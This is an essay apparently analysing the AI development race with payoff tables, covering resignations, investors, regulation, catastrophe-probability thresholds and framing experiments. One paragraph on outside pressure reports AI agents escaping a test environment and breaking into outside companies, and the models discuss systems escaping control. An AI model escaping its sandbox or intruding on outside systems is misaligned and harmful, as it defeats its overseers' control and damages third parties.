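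Coxon's career shows why h would be hard to estimate. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal interview, says that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. When a researcher leaves for a safer rival that is also racing, the rival gains a researcher and the total amount of racing may not fall. Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but he came to believe that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

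One departure probably does little harm to a large company, and a researcher who expects to be replaced has little reason to leave. If several hundred people left together, the company might be unable to train its next model. Employees therefore have a coordination problem of their own. A few resignations may have no effect until enough people expect others to follow, and then h might jump from nearly zero to more than the company can bear. Coxon seems to have had something like this in mind when he urged researchers across the industry to "call for different conditions".

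Coxon's resignation got attention. An Associated Press report in The Times of Israel says that industry leaders agreed in September, after the resignation, on the need to slow down. But the leaders had other reasons to agree. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Nobody can say how much Coxon's resignation contributed to the September statements.

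### Investors

Investors are the main source of v, the cost of restraint, especially for companies that need outside money. Which outcomes they punish matters as much as how hard they punish them. If they punish a company only for slowing down alone, its payoff S falls, but S was already the lowest payoff, so the game stays a prisoner's dilemma. If they also punish a joint slowdown, the payoff R falls too, and the game can become deadlock.

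AI stocks fell in September after several rivals had called for a slowdown at once, which is weak evidence that investors punish a joint slowdown as well as a unilateral one. Investors who feared only that one company would fall behind should have sold that company's shares and bought its rivals'. A fall across the industry fits better with a belief that slower progress means lower profits for everyone. But this was only one bad week, and share prices fall for many reasons.

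An investor with stakes in two competing companies, as Alphabet has through its ownership of Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, has different interests from either company. With the original numbers, and if the payoffs represent money, the companies' combined payoff is 6 when both restrain, 5 when one races alone and 2 when both race. A fund with equal stakes should therefore want mutual restraint, since whatever one company gains by pulling ahead comes partly at the other's expense. But a fund manager who thinks that racing increases total profits, and that others would bear the harm from any catastrophe, would prefer both companies to race.

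Companies also choose how much to expose themselves to investors. Shareholders in a listed company can sell whenever they dislike the news. The Times of Israel reports that OpenAI has postponed its share offering beyond 2026. The delay kept its exposure lower than it might have been, but OpenAI still has to raise money from private investors, who may be no more patient.

Like shareholders, the US government has a reason to oppose an AI slowdown. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI facilities and equipment could reach 2.5% of US national output in 2027. A slowdown that halted much of that spending would hurt the wider economy.

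### Governments

Governments can lower the payoff from racing or from restraint, and in 2026 the US government did more to lower the payoff from restraint. The Trump administration favoured light regulation, partly because it wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and The Times of Israel describes Trump's resistance as one of the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department shows how such pressure works. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had rejected. Although Anthropic was restricting how customers used its models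 rather than how fast it built them, it was in the position of the company that gets S, and its rivals stood to get T.

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the military's demands. If they had made taking the contract damaging enough to their employers, they would have created a penalty that falls only on a company that takes advantage of a rival's restraint. That kind of penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The employees and the military, both outside the two-player game, were therefore pushing the same payoffs in opposite directions.

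Laws that impose duties on AI companies usually change the payoffs less directly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million, which is large enough to concern its board. But a company can meet these duties in full and still build its next model as fast as it can, so the fines add more to the cost of racing carelessly than to the cost of racing itself.

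The legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI seem to think their laws are not enough. In a letter of 4 September posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to pace development together and called such coordinated efforts "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Times of Israel, suggests making companies responsible for the risks their technology creates and limiting their data centres' access to electricity and water. A limit on electricity would directly lower the payoff from racing, because a company needs more power to train larger models faster.

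American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like one. Either company may lawfully slow down by itself. In a stag hunt, two public and independent announcements might give each company enough confidence to hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies need a binding agreement, which carries the greatest legal risk.

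Amodei wanted the US government to give the leading companies an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before addressing safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest in objecting, but his objection also applies to the model, because a slowdown scored as 3 for A and 3 for B may harm a third company that the table leaves out.

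### What happened when people played the roles

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which governments are players alongside companies. The researchers ran these sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play.

Each game had four teams, two representing states, usually the United States and China, and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. In each turn, every team chose up to two policies of its own invention and decided how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the others had chosen. Teams could keep some of their actions secret. A facilitator then worked out the results, sometimes with dice. The teams were heading towards what the designers called radically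 transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that deployed it had to roll dice to find out whether it was safe.

The companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves or tried to get governments to pay for it. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and some were already worried about AI's dangers before the game. Even so, no team delayed the final deployment over safety, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some groups agreed to pause before that stage, and their games tended to end better.

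The government teams played an active part, and cooperation usually happened only when they imposed it by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it. The US held elections every two turns, and a change of president could undo an agreement that had taken years of game time to reach. Companies also influenced governments, and in quite a few games American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policy.

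Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected results like these, since they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The results are also impressions, written up by the three people who ran the games and helped design them, and only 17 of the 43 games have written records. Players also risk much less than a real chief executive does. The games are better evidence of how governments and companies could affect each other than of how likely any outcome is.

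The Intelligence Rising games also offer some support for leaving other outsiders out of the model. In early versions, the designers added teams that could neither do AI research nor govern it, and these teams tended not to affect the outcome much. Employees might be an exception, because in real life they are a large part of a company's research capacity. In the game, researchers were a resource that companies competed for, and they could not write letters or resign in protest.

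### Folding outsiders into the payoffs

A defender of the two-by-two game can answer that employees, investors and governments don't need to be added as players. If racing costs a company 2.5 in fines, the modeler can subtract 2.5 from T and P, as in the table at the start. Economists often do this. A model of two airlines doesn't need to include fuel suppliers as players, because the price of fuel is already part of the airlines' costs.

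Adjusting the payoffs for outside pressure works well when the pressure is stable and both companies know about it. An analyst can include a long-standing tax or an established liability rule directly in the payoffs. This can also work when outsiders react to what the companies do, if they react last and predictably. For example, if staff are certain to leave a company that races alone and certain to stay otherwise, the analyst can subtract the damage from T, the payoff for racing alone, and leave the other payoffs unchanged.

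A two-by-two model works less well when the companies can change the outside pressure on them before they choose whether to race. Suppose a law fines every racing company 2.5, which makes the game a harmony game, and both companies restrain. Suppose also that each company can first lobby for an exemption, and that lobbying costs 0.5 and always succeeds. If only A is exempt, A races and B, still facing the fine, restrains. A gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and B gets 0. If both are exempt, both race, and each gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

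| | B accepts the fine | B seeks an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the fine | 3, 3 | 0, 4.5 |
| A seeks an exemption | 4.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The lobbying is another prisoner's dilemma. Each company seeks an exemption from the fine whatever the other does, both get one, and both race. An analyst who had included the fine in the payoffs but not the lobbying would have predicted mutual restraint.

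The new table still has two players and two actions, as a defender of two-by-two models can fairly point out. But an analyst would have to know that a new table was needed, and this one works only because the government in the example grants every request. A real government might refuse both companies, or exempt only the one it prefers. To predict its decision, the analyst would have to consider what the government wants, which makes it a third player in the game.

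Putnam considered the same kind of shortcut for diplomacy. If a country's preferences didn't depend on the international talks, an analyst could work out the domestic game first and use the result as a fixed input to the international one. He rejected this because the talks often change opinion at home. Something similar may have happened in September 2026. When the rival chief executives called for a slowdown, AI stocks fell, and within days, according to one industry executive quoted in The Times of Israel, senators from both parties had begun to advance new forms of oversight. If both reactions lasted, the chief executives' statements would have lowered the payoffs from both restraint and racing.

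## How uncertain payoffs change which game is being played

The payoffs in the table also depend on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows. Two chief executives with the same values and equally impatient investors may assign different payoffs because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

### A threshold between two games

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a simple model, with four quantities, of how uncertain payoffs change which game is being played. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Building it counts as racing. Restraint means not building it at all, which is stricter than keeping to a safer pace.

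- W is the value of winning, which means being first with a system that stays under its builder's control.
- L is the value of losing to a rival whose system stays under control. The post sets L equal to −W, on the assumption that the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains.
- D is the value of a catastrophe, a large negative number that is the same for both sides.
- q is the probability that the winner loses control of its system and causes the catastrophe.

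If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. Only the first system matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. If neither side builds, nothing happens, and both get 0. The four payoffs are therefore:

- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = qD, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = −(1 − q)W + qD

P is larger than S whenever q is below 1, because a company that joins a rival already building faces the same danger and gains an even chance of winning. But T is larger than R only when (1 − q)W is larger than q|D|, where |D| is D without its minus sign. This happens when q is below W/(W + |D|). The ranking is T, R, P, S (a prisoner's dilemma) below this threshold and R, T, P, S (a stag hunt) above it.

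If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and it falls to 1% if a catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". In this model he would be right only about people who think a catastrophe is less bad than winning is good.

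The post describes a ratio of nine as conservative, since a catastrophe would probably mean human extinction. One reader replied that the ratio could be much lower, because a winner might control the resources of the whole future and an individual leader might expect AI to save him from dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way needs a much higher q to prefer restraint to racing alone.

### Two companies with different estimates

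The post gives both sides the same q, but in this example company A thinks q is 5% and company B thinks it is 20%. The example uses the post's formulas with W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9. The example and the later calculations with these values are illustrations that do not come from the post.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of q | 5% | 20% |
| T, racing alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| R, mutual restraint | 0 | 0 |
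| P, mutual racing | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| S, restraining alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Together, these two rankings produce the "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which mutual racing is the only equilibrium. If B knows A's estimate, both companies race, so an outsider watching them could not tell which one was more worried.

If B doesn't know A's estimate, it has to guess what A will do. If A restrains, B is better off by 1 if it restrains too (0 instead of −1). If A races, B is worse off by 0.8 if it restrains (−2.6 instead of −1.8). B should therefore restrain only if it thinks the probability that A will restrain is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

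Two worried companies can end up racing because each suspects the other is less worried. Suppose both estimate q at 20%, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other's estimate is also 20% and a 60% chance that it is 5%. A company with the 5% estimate always races, so each company believes there is at most a 40% chance that its rival will hold back. That is too low for either to hold back itself, so both race.

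The companies could try to solve this by announcing their estimates. But a company whose private estimate is 5% also has a reason to announce 20%, because if that persuades its rival to hold back, the company gets 0.5 instead of −0.45. An announcement is more convincing if the company also gives something up, for example by delaying a product or letting in outside inspectors.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

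Even when two companies have the same estimate and know it, knowing that their game is a stag hunt isn't enough to predict what they will do, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing such equilibria by risk dominance. When both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action.

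In the post's model, restraint passes this test when q is above 2W/(2W + |D|). If D is −9, that threshold is 2/11, or about 18%. When q is between 10% and 18%, neither company would gain by breaking an agreement to restrain, but a company with no idea what its rival will do should race.

| Estimate of q, shared by both companies | Restrain only if the chance of the rival's restraint is above |
|---|---|
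| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that L, the value of losing, does not appear in the threshold between the two games, so fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but in a stag hunt, fear of losing does raise how sure a company must be that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates too. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a company that thinks q is 20% would need to be 62% sure instead of 44%. People who worry about losing the race may therefore be right that an agreement would be hard to reach, even if they are wrong to think the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

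### Small errors in the estimates

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, showed that a little uncertainty about payoffs can settle which of two equilibria rational players choose. In the AI example, each company would have a slightly wrong estimate of q and know that its rival's estimate is slightly wrong too.

A company whose estimate is below 10% races whatever it expects its rival to do. A company whose estimate is almost exactly 10% thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is roughly a 50% chance that the rival is certain to race. But at 10% a company holds back only if it is almost sure that its rival will too, so it races. Once both companies understand this, a company with an estimate of 11% is in the same position, because its rival will race if the rival's estimate is any lower. The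 argument repeats at 12%, 13% and so on until 18%, where being 50% sure that the rival will hold back is enough for a company to hold back too.

Carlsson and van Damme's full result also requires a second chain of reasoning, which starts from high values of q. If restraint is dominant at some of these values, companies with slightly lower estimates will restrain too, and repeating the argument extends restraint down to the same 18% threshold. Each company then races if its estimate is below 18% and restrains if it is above, so the companies end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

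This result therefore requires each action to be dominant somewhere in the range of possible games. The post's basic model does not meet this condition for restraint, because P is larger than S unless catastrophe is certain (q = 1), when the two are equal. The argument therefore shows only that companies with estimates below 18% race. Those with higher estimates may restrain or race, depending on what they expect of each other.

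The argument also assumes that executives can reason through many steps, each of which requires working out what the rival has worked out about them. Few people reason through ten such steps, so it is safer to conclude only that companies are likely to race when their payoffs barely make the game a stag hunt.

### If the second system can also fail

In the post's model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The author acknowledges in the comments that the results change if a loser's system can cause one too.

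Suppose that when both companies build, each system has an independent chance q of escaping control, and that either escape would cause the catastrophe. At B's estimate of 20% for q, the chance that at least one system escapes is 36%. B's payoff from mutual racing falls from −1.8 to −3.24, while its payoff from restraining alone stays at −2.6 because only A's system exists in that case. B now restrains whatever A does, so its payoffs are those of a harmony game. A, which estimates q at 5%, still races, so the predicted outcome changes from both companies racing to A racing alone.

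With these numbers, restraint becomes dominant once q is above about 11%, and the game remains a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%. If a failed system in second place had only a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, restraint would become dominant at 22%. Since restraint is now dominant at high values of q, Carlsson and van Damme's condition holds.

Two people could agree on W, D and q but still disagree about which game the companies are playing, because only one of them expects the first superintelligent system to stop all the others.

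### If a lead does not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) change the game in a different way in *Against racing to AGI*, whose argument is mainly about states. They start from a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, then revise it in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
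| Mutual racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T and R tie |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first revision makes mutual racing worse but doesn't change what either side should do. The second concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough, because a rival can catch up by training a system on the leader's outputs, stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. They don't consider any of these points conclusive, and they accept that AI systems that rapidly improve their successors could open a wide gap.

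They say that racing stops being the dominant strategy once T and R tie. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does as well as restraint if the rival restrains and better if the rival races, so a cautious player would still race. The argument therefore needs its last step, which depends on how much cooperation would achieve. They expect cooperation to make AI safer and to lower the risk of war, but they do not estimate how likely states are to cooperate on the scale required.

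In the post's model, the chance of catastrophe lowers both T, the payoff for racing alone, and P, the payoff when both companies race, because a company racing alone can also lose control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave T at 4 when they add the dangers of racing and lower it only when they question the lead. A more pessimistic reader could reach their stag hunt without the argument about leads by applying the same dangers to a company that races alone.

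Doubts about whether a lead will last also change the post's threshold. If a lead lasted only a third of the time, and finishing first otherwise brought no benefit, W and L would shrink to a third of their size. The threshold would fall from 10% to under 4%, and company A, which estimates q at 5%, would be in a stag hunt. Losing a lead this often seems more plausible for companies than for states, because researchers and ideas move so easily between companies.

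If losing becomes less bad while winning stays as good, the game can change in the other direction. Suppose L is 0 because a company whose rival builds safe AI ends up no worse off than if nobody had built it. Mutual racing is then worth slightly more to company A than mutual restraint (0.025 against 0), and A's game is deadlock.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar threshold. Each round of its game is a deadlock, because unsafe development is dominant and both players do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who always play safe do better over the whole race than two who never do.

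### If the race has already started

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result. In its model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy gets most or all of the prize, but if the system fails, both suffer the same catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two.

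Suppose, using numbers that are not Tan's, that the prize is worth 1, the catastrophe −9, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the cost of deployment is 0.1. The leader expects 0.8 − 1.8 − 0.1 = −1.1, and a follower who gets none of the prize expects −1.8. Leading is better by 0.7, and this difference would be the same if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because it turns more deployments into expected losses without preventing any of them.

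The same cancellation occurs in the post's model. The difference between P and S is (1 − q)W, which does not include D, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice of a company that expects its rival to race. Unlike Tan's model, the post's model includes mutual restraint, so a company can also compare T with R. D does not cancel in that comparison because nobody causes a catastrophe when nobody builds. Tan's players compare only being first with being second, because Tan assumes that someone is about to deploy.

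Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues. They model two countries deciding whether to start racing, while he models a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first. Even in their model, though, one country is certain to build AGI. Restraint means building it more carefully, which is much milder than restraint in the post.

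Whether Tan's model fits AI companies therefore depends on whether a company can still reasonably hope that its rivals will hold back. OpenAI held back its newest AI model in September 2026, which suggests that acceleration is not completely automatic. But holding back a release doesn't stop research, and a rival might reasonably see it as only a delay.

Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and it gives that player a reason to race. If the company puts its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 25%, being first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at −9, this is worth 0.9, almost as much as the prize. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, so the people who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to build it first.

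With the same beliefs, the post's model still gives a stag hunt, but restraint requires much more confidence in the rival. A company that puts both risks at 20% needs to be 44% sure that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself, but this rises to 71% if it puts its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 25%. If each company thinks it is the safer one, both need that higher level of confidence, although at least one of them must be wrong.

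Tan's remedies follow from the cancellation. A penalty that falls only on the company that deploys an unsafe system does not cancel out, so it can deter deployment. Guaranteeing the runner-up a share of the prize also helps because it makes finishing second less bad, and an equal split removes any gain from finishing first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the two sides are equally strong. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Depending on how bad they think the catastrophe would be, both may pause, both may race, or they may face something like a stag hunt. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. None of the five symmetric games describes this case, since the two sides rank the outcomes differently.

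Roussel and colleagues find that mutual racing is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, and that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause more stable. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### What company leaders say about the risk

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has often said between 10% and 20%. Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called it "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

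The post concludes from this that cooperation should be possible by the leaders' own views. Whether it is depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Someone who puts the risk at 25% is in a stag hunt if catastrophe is more than three times as bad as winning is good. At 10% it has to be more than nine times as bad, and at 1% more than ninety-nine times. None of the four has published a ratio, and an estimate of "not zero" is compatible with either game.

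The leaders' figures are also poor estimates of q. They describe different outcomes, some much worse than others, and they mostly concern AI as a whole. In the model, q is the chance of catastrophe if a particular company builds the first superintelligent system. Amodei could believe that AI carries a 25% risk overall and that the risk would be much lower if Anthropic built that system first.

Researchers also disagree about the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them in which between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or higher. A ratio of nine sets the threshold at 10%, near the middle of the researchers' estimates.

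### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of simple tables can reply that this precision is unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond the order of the payoffs, and that order is enough to find the equilibria of a two-by-two game.

This reply works when the uncertainty stays on one side of a threshold. If both companies think q is between 1% and 5%, and that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing is dominant throughout the range and a better estimate wouldn't change the prediction. If they think q is between 30% and 50%, they can be just as sure that they are in a stag hunt. They can't tell from the ranking which equilibrium to expect, but restraint is also the safer choice at those levels.

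The reply fails when the range of possible values includes a threshold at which the game changes. A company that thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 20% can't tell from the two payoff rankings whether to treat the game as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so it has to average the payoffs. In this model that is the same as using the average q, 12.5%, which makes T −0.25 and R 0. The averaged game is a stag hunt, but the company should restrain itself only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will.

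Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe can matter even more. A company might think q is 5% and that a catastrophe is equally likely to be 9 or 99 times as bad as winning is good. If it used only the lower figure, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But the average is 54 times, which puts the threshold below 2%, so the company is in a stag hunt.

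## How calling it a race affects behaviour

Anyone who fills in the payoffs in a two-by-two game assumes that they stay the same whatever people call the situation. Critics of the phrase "AI race" argue instead that companies and governments behave differently when they think of themselves as racing, so the phrase helps to create the contest it describes.

Suppose two worlds start with the same companies, technology, customers and laws, but everyone in one calls AI development a race and everyone in the other calls it a shared safety problem. If the companies then behave differently, the description must have changed what somebody believes or wants.

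### Four ways a name could matter

The name given to a competition could change what each company expects of its rivals. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, imagine two stag hunts that differ only in name. In both, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the other gets 8. If one game is called "let's get 9" and the other "let's get 7", people might cooperate in the first and not in the second. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that the other player will, so even a slight loss of confidence could change her choice.

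Calling the competition a race could also change what people want. In an earlier example, a chief executive valued leading at an extra 3, which put her in a prisoner's dilemma while her company's owners were in a stag hunt. If she values the lead only because everyone treats AI as a race, the word has changed her game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments and investors might also react to the word "race". Holland Michel (2023) lists the idea that AI development is "a race" among the dominant assumptions behind AI policy. Legislators who share this assumption will be slower to fine a company for racing, and investors who share it will sell their shares more readily if a company slows down.

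Finally, calling AI development a race could affect who joins the field. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that widespread concern about AI research could discourage even people who don't share the concern. She compares this to how almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, including people who like them. Talk of a race might instead attract people who love to win and put off cautious ones. A company's ranking of the outcomes could then change because its staff changed, even if nobody changed their mind.

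### The Wall Street Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on how a game's name affects play. Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The experimenters told half of each group that it was the "Wall Street Game" and the other half that it was the "Community Game", and changed nothing else. People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, predicted who would cooperate in the first round.

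Those predictions were useless, but the name had a large effect. *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), a blogger's summary of the study, reports that first-round cooperation was 30 to 40 percentage points higher in the Community Game. The people making the predictions had expected a difference of only 15 to 20 points.

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven experiments on labels. Besides Liberman's, three compared "Community" with a competitive label in a two-player prisoner's dilemma and reported the size of the difference: Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (*Social framing effects*, 2012), De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015), and Columbus and colleagues (2020).

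| Experiment | Players | Competitive label | Extra cooperation under "Community" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | 48 | Wall Street | 34.6 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 448 | Stock Market | 18.5 points |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | 52 | Banker | −8.9 points |
| Columbus and colleagues | 204 | Stock Exchange | 10.7 points |

The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment, which is a reason to expect the true effect to be smaller. Labels also seem to matter less in games with more than two players.

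Bernold and colleagues ran one of these larger games with 188 people in Zurich. Each player in a group of four had 20 points and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player therefore got back only 0.4 of each point they put in. When people played once, calling it the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game" made no significant difference. When they played ten rounds with changing partners, contributions started similar but averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Most of the gap came from people who had earlier shown that they cared about others' earnings. They kept giving in the Community Game, but their contributions fell by about half in the Wall Street Game. However, the experimenters used each name in only two sessions, and people in a session kept meeting one another, so one session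 that went badly could account for part of the gap.

A study in Bonn found the opposite effect. Dufwenberg and colleagues had 255 people, mostly students, play a similar game in groups of three, and they gave less when the instructions used the phrase "the community experiment" instead of "the experiment". The researchers could not explain the result, but suggested that the same word may raise different expectations in different populations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) also found higher contributions under the label "Wall Street" than under "Community".

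Names can therefore change behaviour, but the direction is hard to predict. None of the eleven experiments used the word "race", so we cannot infer its effect from their results.

### Expectations or desires

Ellingsen and colleagues tested whether the Community label made people want to cooperate more or only made them expect more cooperation from others. They had some pairs choose at the same time and others choose in turn. A player who moves second doesn't have to guess what the first will do, so if the label made people want to cooperate more, second players should still have cooperated more under it. But the label's effect disappeared when people moved in turn, and also when only one of the two players controlled her own action.

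The researchers concluded that labels work through beliefs and help people coordinate. Other evidence mostly supports this. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* found that the effect of the name disappeared after accounting for players' beliefs. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) tested labels in a game where only one person makes a decision, and Bernold and colleagues report that these labels had little effect.

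Expectations about a partner shouldn't affect what a player does in a prisoner's dilemma, so the money was probably not the players' whole payoff. Many people dislike taking advantage of someone who has cooperated. If that dislike lowers a player's payoff from doing so by 2.5, it has the same effect as the earlier penalty on racing alone. She is then in a stag hunt and should cooperate if she is more than two-thirds sure that her partner will. A name that raises her confidence from 60% to 70% will therefore change what she does. Bernold and colleagues found that 60% to 77% of their players, depending on the game's name, gave more when others gave more.

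The experiments therefore don't support the idea that a friendlier name could get companies out of a true prisoner's dilemma by changing what they expect of each other, though such a name could help companies in a stag hunt.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In the example above, the player's beliefs affect her choice but not her payoffs. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends directly on what people believe as well as on what they do.

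Dufwenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who can divide $1,000 with a stranger as she likes. She feels guilty if she gives less than she thinks the stranger expects. She may give half if the experimenter calls it the "let's split a grand" game, but small change if the experimenter calls it the "German tipping game". The name changes how much she thinks the stranger expects. It can't be affecting her prediction of what he will do, because he has no choice to make.

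We can apply the same idea to AI companies. Suppose their payoffs are those of the usual prisoner's dilemma, but A's chief executive feels guilty about racing against a rival that trusted her to hold back. Let e be the probability she thinks B assigned to her holding back. Her guilt lowers her T from 5 to 5 − 3e.

If everyone expects a race, e is 0 and T is 5, so A's chief executive is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. If everyone expects restraint, e is 1 and T is 2, which is less than the R of 3, so she is in a stag hunt and has no reason to race while B holds back. If B's chief executive responds to expectations in the same way, either expectation can come true. The game changes from one type to the other at e = 2/3, and a table with a fixed T can't represent both.

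The Bonn experiment provides some evidence that people think this way. Among the participants who gave anything, those who thought others expected more of them gave more. But the researchers asked about expectations after people had contributed, so some may have reported beliefs that fitted what they had just done. In each version of the experiment, between 28% and 32% of participants gave nothing even though they thought others expected something. Guilt towards a competitor is probably even weaker, although an executive might mind disappointing her own staff.

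### From students to companies

Bernold's participants earned about $37 each, plus a small fee for turning up. A chief executive deciding whether to delay a model has billions of dollars at stake. *Friend or Foe?* (List, 2006) studied a prisoner's dilemma on a television game show, where contestants played for between $200 and more than $22,000. Those stakes are closer to real ones, but the game had the same name for everyone, so we can't tell from it whether the name still affects behaviour when the sums are large.

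The students also had little to go on except the game's name, whereas executives have sales figures, years of experience with their rivals and firm views about what sort of contest they are in. Such views can affect behaviour even when nobody supplies a label. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* describes a Japanese study in which people who thought the games resembled collaborative situations cooperated more. An executive who has thought of AI as a race for ten years may not act differently because someone calls it something else.

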